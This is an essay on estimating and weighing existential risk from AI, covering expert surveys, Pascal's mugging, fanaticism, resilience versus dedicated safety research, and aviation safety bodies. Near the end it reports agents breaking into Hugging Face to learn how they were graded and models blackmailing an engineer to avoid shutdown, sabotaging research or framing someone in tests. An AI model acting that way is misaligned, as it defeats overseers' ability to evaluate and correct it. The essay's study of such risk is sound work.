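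A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Using the mean instead of the median therefore roughly triples the result of an expected-value calculation. Someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, but a minority of very high estimates pulls it up.

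In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from overlapping text that probably included the surveys. They mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations.

The answer depends greatly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a median answer of 40 to 60 per cent to nearly the same question. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

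Estimates from prominent individuals range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20 per cent for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy. Doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates, just as it raises very low ones. If Yampolskiy's argument has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10 per cent in that case, the overall risk is about 91 per cent.

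The figures are also hard to compare because people define the catastrophe differently and often leave out the time period. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such numbers sound scientific without data behind them. The criticism is fair, but Shendruk also restated the claim as a risk "by 2030", which makes it much more alarming.

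Forecasting panels ask more precise questions. In May and June 2026, researchers asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
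| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which came three months after the survey closed, makes the slow scenario harder to believe.

The experts considered a smaller disaster much more likely. They gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. The infrastructure errors are close to what the argument from rare software failure describes, though 50 deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

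The wording of a question can also change the answers. After an earlier tournament, the research team said in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that they had been surprised by how much the public's answers depended on whether the question asked for odds or probabilities. The institute has also had to correct its own wording. *Introducing LEAP* says the institute first reported 23 per cent as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened.

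### Does a good forecasting record carry over?

*Superforecasters* are people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, such as who will win an election. Kauk notes that in that earlier tournament, their estimates of existential risk differed from the subject experts' by roughly a factor of ten. A policymaker might be tempted to trust the superforecasters because of their record.

Some of their skill probably carries over. They are used to starting from how often similar things have happened, and to giving probabilities that are consistent with each other. But they have to choose what counts as similar. Someone who starts from new technologies will note that none has wiped out humanity, while someone who starts from contact between species will note that more capable species have often displaced less capable ones. Forecasters soon learn from the outcome of an ordinary question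 which comparison was better, but they won't have that feedback on a question about 2100 for decades.

Very small probabilities are hard to check even when the outcomes become known. If a forecaster gave about 3,000 events a one in 1,000 chance each and none of them happened, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that such events happen no more than once in 1,000 times. Hardly anyone has such a record, and the events in it would be nothing like an AI catastrophe.

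Experts' forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI agents solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, less than a year later. This suggests that the experts expected slower progress, although one early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60 per cent. Since the 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely, forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress may also underestimate the risk. But the panel's view of how speed affects risk is also a judgement, with no past record to test it against.

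### Deciding without a trusted probability

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster. It argues that people have to work with rough expert judgements whenever doing nothing is also a choice, and that the engineers had no large statistical trials either. But the engineers did have the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and nobody has anything comparable for advanced AI.

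If engineers can say only that the chance of the $100 billion flood is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the $100 million programme that removes a tenth of that chance is worth between $10 million and $500 million, which could be less or more than it costs. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a flood whether or not the country buys the programme, but buying it also costs $100 million, so under maximin the country should not buy it. The same is true of any costly safeguard that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out, even though people often think of maximin as the most cautious rule. If the programme removed the danger completely, maximin would support paying almost $100 billion for it, however unlikely the flood.

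A more useful rule is to keep the whole range of probabilities and judge each option by its expected loss at the worst probability in that range. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $5 billion without the programme and $4.6 billion with it, including its cost, so the country should buy it. But the decision then depends on the most pessimistic estimate in the range, so people will argue over whose estimates to include. Estimates of AI risk run from 0 to 99.9 per cent, so the outcome of that argument would determine the policy.

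The *precautionary principle* has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This weak version is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much to spend. Under stronger versions, nobody may go ahead with a risky activity until they have shown it is safe.

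The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries risk. New control software might contain a fault that floods the town, and so might the old software. A government that had to wait for proof of safety could neither install the new software nor keep the old. A strong version would also forbid both building advanced AI and giving up the cures it might bring. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

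Sunstein still supported a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would use maximin only when three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. These conditions address much of Sunstein's objection because they usually identify one option as the dangerous one. Whether they apply to AI is disputed, because people who hope it will cure major diseases care a great deal about the gains.

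A government can sometimes avoid choosing between rules. The dam programme would be worth buying at every probability in the engineers' range if it cost $5 million, and at none of them if it cost $600 million. At the actual price of $100 million, evidence that the chance of a flood was at least 2 per cent would justify the programme, even if the engineers couldn't agree on a single figure.

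## Does expected value still guide us when probabilities are tiny?

Expected value can be a questionable guide even when everyone agrees on the probability of a disaster. If the probability is tiny but the loss is vast, their product can still be large. Maximizing expected value then means giving up something certain for a minute chance of preventing the loss. Philosophers disagree about whether people should do this.

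### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. The arrows are shorthand for huge numbers. With two arrows, $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, the number is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and with four it is far larger.

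The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a common way to formalise the preference for simple explanations gives a hypothesis a probability of about $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Changing the threat from a thousand deaths to $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ adds only a few bits, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI reasoning this way would let such threats override everything else. He wouldn't have paid the stranger himself, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why not.

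One reply is that the stranger might just as easily kill the people because you paid. Ord and colleagues made a similar point about dropping a pencil. This reply works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If paying is even slightly more likely to save the people than to kill them, that difference multiplied by $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is still enormous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain in days is

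$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99$$

and he hands over the wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have made a bigger promise. Every quantity is finite, so Pascal can't blame the result on the mathematics of infinity, as people often do with the original Pascal's wager about heaven.

Pascal's mugger doesn't have to claim magical powers if future generations count morally. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of a particular ale. He explains that the brewery also develops vaccines, and that without another £2 for its electricity bill it may fail to stop a disease that would end humanity.

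In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who estimate the number of future lives at $10^{24}$, or $10^{14}$ on cautious assumptions. On the cautious estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. On the main estimate, if each life is valued at $14.2 million, a $100 million programme would break even by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 140 billion trillion. Almost any project with a conceivable link to human survival could claim a reduction that small.

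Economists could shrink these totals by discounting the future. At 1 per cent a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount lives merely because they come later. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, avoided the question by counting only present people in the main case.

### The devil's offers

Most people would refuse to pay the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to find a consistent rule that lets them. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on:

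| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 99% |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | 50% |
| 4,603 | $10^{4603}$ | 1% |
| 50,000 | $10^{50000}$ | about 2 in $10^{22}$ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, since it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk. But someone who accepts them all has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

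- *Recklessness* means giving up any certain good, however great, for any chance, however small, of a large enough finite gain. Other philosophers use the name *fanaticism* for nearly the same view.
- *Timidity* means that at some point a very slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize.
- *Non-transitivity* means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

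Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, but they work out the problems with the other two options. Suppose a timid person has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and would not exchange it for a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of people, however large. Someone offers to improve the rescue so that, if it succeeds, it saves 10,000 people 99 times in a hundred and 999 people otherwise. That is plainly better. The next improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the rescue has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the kind of gamble the timid person rejected. Each step was clearly an improvement, so the timid person must either refuse one of them or give up transitivity.

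Recklessness has other problems besides the devil's last ticket. A reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, because some finite prize would be large enough to justify the gamble and an infinite one is better still. That person then has to take seriously every religion that promises eternal life.

### A defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain, smaller good. In Wilkinson's main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He thinks funding the physics is better, even if that chance is one in $10^{100}$.

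He admits that this feels wrong but distrusts the feeling, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to doubt snap judgements, but many people still reject fanaticism after careful thought.

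Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. He calls one version the Indology objection, after the study of India's history and culture:

1. Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain.
2. She judges each option by the total value of the world, including everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley. She is very unsure how good or bad life there was.
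3. If this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the world's total up to any given level, and more likely for some levels. The gamble is then better by *stochastic dominance*, a principle that hardly anyone denies.
4. But if she spent years learning exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, she would stop thinking the gamble better, whatever she had learned.

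She must therefore prefer the gamble now, even though she knows the facts would change her mind. If the chance is one in a billion, her uncertainty about the past has to be on the scale of a billion lives, which isn't absurd for someone who counts all of history.

Fanatics have the same problem, which weakens this argument. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2^n$ units of value if that takes $n$ tosses. The expected prize is infinite, because each possible number of tosses adds 1 to it. An improved game that always pays one unit more is better by stochastic dominance, so a fanatic must prefer it. But whatever it pays will be finite, and he would swap any finite prize for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game. He therefore prefers the improved game knowing that, once he sees its result, he will prefer the ordinary one. Kosonen shows that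 he would even pay $50 to avoid a later offer to swap his winnings for the ordinary game for a $100 fee, though he could refuse the swap.

Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined the arguments from distant events and found the ethics of huge numbers "deeply weird and full of surprises". Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, suggests a middle position: a reasonable person may have no settled preference between some safe options and some long shots. This position avoids several contradictions but doesn't help someone decide where to send money.

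### Three ways to refuse the mugger

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In the eighteenth century, Buffon set the limit at one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton's own limit is about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, and he accepts that other reasonable people may choose differently.

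Kosonen lists several problems with such limits. Taking a gamble just above the limit is hardly less fanatical than taking one just below it. The rule also depends on how people describe events. The probability that an asteroid ends humanity this century might be above the limit, but the probability that one does so between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is far below it, so someone who divides the century into hours could ignore the risk from asteroids entirely. In its simplest form, the rule treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of saving a life as worthless.

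One repair is to ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. This avoids the problem of descriptions, but Kosonen shows that people who follow the repaired rule can pay for something they could have kept for free. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore will either still produce fanatical choices or lead to cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

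**Capping value.** If there is an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, no promise is big enough to make up for a tiny probability. Suppose the value of saving $n$ lives is

$$N\left(1 - e^{-n/N}\right)$$

with $N$ equal to 10 billion. Saving a few lives counts almost in full, but no rescue can be worth more than 10 billion. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of saving any number of people is then worth at most a millionth of a life, and the mugger gets nothing.

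A cap on value causes problems when probabilities are ordinary. With this formula, saving 100 billion people for certain is better than a 99.99 per cent chance of saving a trillion trillion. Beckstead and Thomas add that the value of helping people today would depend on how many good lives there had already been in distant galaxies, since those lives might have used up most of the available value. Kosonen notes that the usual axioms of expected utility theory require a cap. Capping value is therefore orthodox in decision theory, but it is awkward in ethics. People would also have to choose where to set the cap, and Weitzman's critics faced a similar choice with his minimum level of consumption.

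Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal sensibly doubts larger promises more. He thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times the money, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, bigger promises have lower expected value.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability might fall as the stakes grow. If one person's choice decides the fate of $N$ others, very few people can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should start with a probability of about one in $N$ that they are. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty" and reports Yudkowsky's objection that it could make people dismiss claims they have good reason to believe. When billions of lives are at stake, evidence can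 overcome the penalty. For example, very few people command a missile-warning station, but an officer on duty in one has no doubt about where he is. If $10^{24}$ lives were at stake, the chance that he was mad or dreaming would keep his evidence from being strong enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related correction in 2011. Suppose the good that projects do follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project will do $X$ units of good, with a standard error also equal to $X$. Combining the two gives an expected value of

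$$\frac{X}{1 + X^2}$$

This is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000. The correction is sound if the bell curve is right. But a few projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done far more good than a bell curve fitted to ordinary charities would allow. The correction would be much weaker under a distribution with a heavier tail.

### How much is a safer century worth?

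The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of $L$ instead. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should place less value on reducing that danger briefly, because a later disaster will probably end the future they hoped to save.

In his simplest model, each century of human life has a value $v$, and each century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is

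$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} v(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If people lower the risk in this century alone by an amount $d$, the gain is $dv/r$. Kosonen cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is one in six. Using that as the extinction risk in every century, and counting 10 billion lives per century, a cut of a millionth of a percentage point is worth

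$$\frac{10^{-8} \times 10^{10}}{1/6} = 600 \text{ lives}$$

instead of a million. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth exactly one century, whatever $r$ is.

In another paper, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad points out that a reduction in risk can sound small but require the remaining risk to be very low. Lowering the total risk over a billion years by a millionth of a percentage point would require humanity to have at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving the whole period, which means the average risk per century can't be more than about two in a million. He also objects that many calculations assume a population close to the most the Earth or the galaxy could support, although birth rates have been falling in most countries.

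The main reply is that we may live in a "time of perils", when the risk is unusually high but will fall if humanity gets through it. If the risk drops to one in 10,000 per century after this century, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries, and the same small reduction in risk is again worth a million lives. Supporters suggest people might become safer by settling other planets or building AI that protects them. Thorstad thinks they have given too little reason to expect such a large and lasting fall.

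They don't have to be confident of it, however. Someone who gives the time of perils a 1 per cent chance, and Thorstad's model the rest, should value the cut at about 10,600 lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the less likely theory, so someone who distrusts small chances of vast gains may distrust this reply too, although 1 per cent is far higher than the probability in the mugger's case. Even under Thorstad's model alone, the cut would be worth about 600 lives, or $8.5 billion at the American value per life. His objection also hardly affects a calculation that counts only people alive today.

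### Three probabilities in safety work

A claim that software safety work has "a tiny chance" of averting a catastrophe can refer to the chance that the catastrophe happens, the chance that a whole programme prevents it, or the chance that one person or grant does. These can differ by a factor of a million. A summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives figures for AI that she considers conservative. They put the risk of extinction from AI over the next 100 years at one in 1,000, well below most expert estimates, and assume that $1 billion of safety work removes a hundredth of that risk. If the money goes out in equal grants of $100,000, and each contributes equally, the results are:

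| | Probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| The $1 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| One $100,000 grant prevents it | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

Each grant would save eight lives on average, at a cost of $12,500 a life. This case doesn't depend on counting future generations, and if a life is valued at $14.2 million, the grants would be worth more than they cost even if they were 1,000 times less effective. But the assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk is a guess, as were similar figures in the calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley.

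A risk of one in 1,000 is not a case of Pascal's mugging, and a risk of 1 per cent certainly isn't, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely losses. Someone who ignores probabilities below some limit still has to decide whether to apply it to the risk of extinction, the chance that a safety programme prevents extinction, or the chance that a single grant does. Under Buffon's limit, the risk of extinction is large enough to count, but the programme's chance of preventing it is not. Under Condorcet's, the programme's chance also counts, but no single grant's does. Under Monton's, all three count.

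Kosonen thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the grants one by one. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and each available interceptor has a one in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Under Buffon's limit, nobody should launch any of them, although 100,000 interceptors would together have more than a 99 per cent chance of success. A commenter on the summary objects that a donor controls only her own donation, so she has no reason to care about a probability that depends on what other people do. This objection is a difficulty for donors who ignore small probabilities. Donors who use expected value can add up the contributions, and a government choosing the whole programme can judge it by its overall chance of success.

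The grant has only a small chance of preventing the catastrophe, mostly because many people share the work, whereas the mugger is unlikely to deliver because his story is almost certainly false. He would almost certainly be lying even if a million people paid him, but the chance of preventing the catastrophe would rise if 10,000 funders each paid for a useful piece of safety work.

Voting also offers a tiny chance of a large benefit. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that one vote in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would be worth $100 more to each of 300 million people, a vote for that candidate had an expected value of $500 to the country. Few people think voters are being fooled by a large benefit with a tiny probability, as the victim is in Pascal's mugging.

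But an election is certain to happen, past results show how close it is likely to be, and a vote for one candidate can't help the other. Safety work has none of these advantages. A repair can introduce a new fault, and research that makes a system look safer may lead people to use it for more dangerous tasks. If a grant has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 in a billion chance of causing one, its net benefit is a tenth of what it would be without the added risk.

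Seat belts are another familiar defence against an unlikely disaster. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, and a belt about halves a front-seat passenger's risk of dying. On a ten-mile trip, the belt therefore has about a one in 20 million chance of saving the wearer's life. At the American value of a statistical life, that chance is worth about 70 cents, a good return on the two seconds it takes to buckle up.

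The comparison between seat belts and safety research fails in two ways. First, researchers have measured how well seat belts work in a huge number of crashes, but nobody has measured how well safety research prevents a global catastrophe. Second, drivers make many trips and their accidents are largely independent, so the number of lives seat belts save across a country comes close to its expected value. Wilkinson argues that the same averaging supports fanatical choices in ethics, since countless people make separate gambles and some will succeed. But safety grants aimed at the same catastrophe are not separate gambles, because they all depend on whether that one event happens, so their results don't average out.

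The case for safety work becomes more like the mugging if its supporters respond to a lower probability by counting more future lives. Suppose new evidence cuts the risk of extinction from AI from one in 1,000 to one in a billion. The $1 billion programme would then save an expected 0.08 of a life among people alive today, worth about $1.1 million, which would no longer justify funding it. If supporters counted $10^{24}$ future lives, the programme would still save an expected ten trillion, and hardly any discovery about software could count against it.

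## Does preventing rare failures need dedicated research?

People can agree that a rare catastrophe is worth preventing and still doubt that preventing it requires a dedicated field of research. Software companies already pay staff to test and repair their products, and they lose customers when the products fail. In the break-even formula, $r$ includes only the risk that a programme removes beyond what would have been removed without it. If ordinary engineering will remove most of the risk, there is little left for dedicated safety work to remove.

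### Learning from failures as they come

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting a danger and preventing it. *Resilience* means being able to cope with dangers that nobody predicted, and to recover and learn from them. A town that builds a higher wall against its river is anticipating floods, while one that buys generators, boats and a field hospital is becoming more resilient, and can use most of them after an earthquake too. The wall is the better buy if the town knows that the river is its main danger, but Wildavsky thought governments usually know much less than that. He also objected to demanding proof that something is safe before anyone tries it, because people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting errors while they are small.

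*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes a similar view of AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They hold developers and the organisations that use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They think market forces will often give both enough incentive to do this, and that regulation should provide the incentive where markets don't.

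Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. This is a small sample, and regulators were partly responsible for these outcomes. They concede that the market did much worse with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a harm.

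It is even harder for customers to punish companies for the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose one company's product has a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful rival's has a one in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the careless company still has a 90 per cent chance of having caused no catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for its rival, so customers who judge by past record can hardly tell the two apart.

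Narayanan and Kapoor's point about learning from use is stronger. They describe a sepsis-detection tool that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks first, and to shut down a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch some quickly, long before anyone gives it an important job.

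Two developments count against relying on trials on minor tasks. First, AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can safeguard against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). Second, a trial protects people only if it is secure, and OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents broke in to find out how OpenAI was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

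Kapoor and Narayanan still favour resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned against "the false comfort of prediction". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Bommasani, they called for a broad set of defences, of which alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one. The three consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

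But ordinary business doesn't produce much resilience either. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. Protecting them would take legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at. So resilience needs dedicated funding too, even if less of the money goes to AI laboratories.

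The two sides also disagree less about research than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path more precisely. This uncertainty is a reason to fund research, and Dietterich and Horvitz similarly asked in 2015 for studies of whether the risk was significant. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, but with more attention to how people use and misuse AI.

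### When learning from failure comes too late

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change the system. A gym whose software fails on leap day can fix the bug the next day. But if a failure would kill most of the people who might have learned from it, or release something nobody can take back, people have to fix the flaw before it causes the failure.

A supporter of resilience can answer that there are usually signs of trouble before the first disaster. Similar failures came before both the Lion Air crash and the Tyler overdoses, but the people who needed the warning didn't get it. A failure that occurs only under a rare combination of conditions may also give no warning.

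In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made an early case for dedicated safety research in machine learning. They proposed four areas of work: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them, aligning them, and protecting against hazards in how people handle them, such as cyberattacks. They gave three reasons for not leaving this work to normal development.

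One argument for dedicated research is that safety work takes time. A report for the US Department of Defense found that developers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in a project. The internet's designers, for example, built an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully fixed the problem. It also takes time to find out whether a method is sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the flaw.

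Another reason is that the methods for ordinary software don't carry over well to trained models. The last reason is that companies under competitive pressure cut corners. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Boeing, which hurried the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and to the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood". *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) adds that AI companies have limited reason to pay for adequate safeguards because they don't bear the cost of harms spread across society. The company that ran the dams had the same limited incentive.

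The argument about time is weaker than it was in 2021. AI agents now do in hours some research that used to take people months, and computers can check a proof like Kempe's. But a fault that appears only after two years of use still takes two years to observe, and new models replace old ones before then.

### What independent safety bodies achieved

Aviation has the longest experience of paying people to work only on safety. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish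 them. The year before, Congress had made the accident investigator, the NTSB, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The NTSB can't make rules or issue fines, but it can criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises an airline.

The same crash led the FAA to require a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Don Bateman, an engineer at a private company, had already developed one, so the remedy came from ordinary engineering, but it took an accident and a regulator to get it into every large airliner. Flying has become far safer since then, but engines, radar and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the safety bodies.

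NASA's experience shows how a dedicated safety body can fail. After losing Challenger in 1986, NASA created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency, and in 1993 it opened a centre to check critical software independently. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions without a loss after Challenger, then lost Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, much as their predecessors had treated the eroded seals before the Challenger accident. The investigators found that the safety staff were not truly independent, partly because the shuttle programme funded them.

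NASA then set up a safety centre with its own budget and had astronauts inspect the heat shield in orbit. None of the remaining 22 flights ended in disaster. This is only weak evidence that the changes made flights safer, because if the risk had stayed at one in 100 per flight, NASA would still have had an 80 per cent chance of 22 safe flights.

These bodies do dedicated safety work, but they mostly learn from accidents and near misses, which is closer to Wildavsky's resilience than to anticipation. Their record is a good argument for having independent investigators of AI incidents, but a weaker one for research into failures that nobody has yet seen.

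### Does research make AI systems fail less?

Research on AI alignment has produced measurable results, although mostly on failures common enough to test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its misbehaviour over three such tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

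| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training behind it looked least like the test. That training also produced the best overall score on a broader audit. Training on close copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in audits it had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

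For the failures on the test, these figures translate directly into $r$. Going from 22 to 15 per cent removes about a third of them, and going from 22 to 3 per cent removes 86 per cent. The $r$ in the break-even formula is about catastrophes, however, and few of those may resemble the test. If a share $s$ of the catastrophic risk comes from failures like the tested ones, and training removes a fraction $r_1$ of that part and $r_2$ of the rest, then

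$$r = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_2$$

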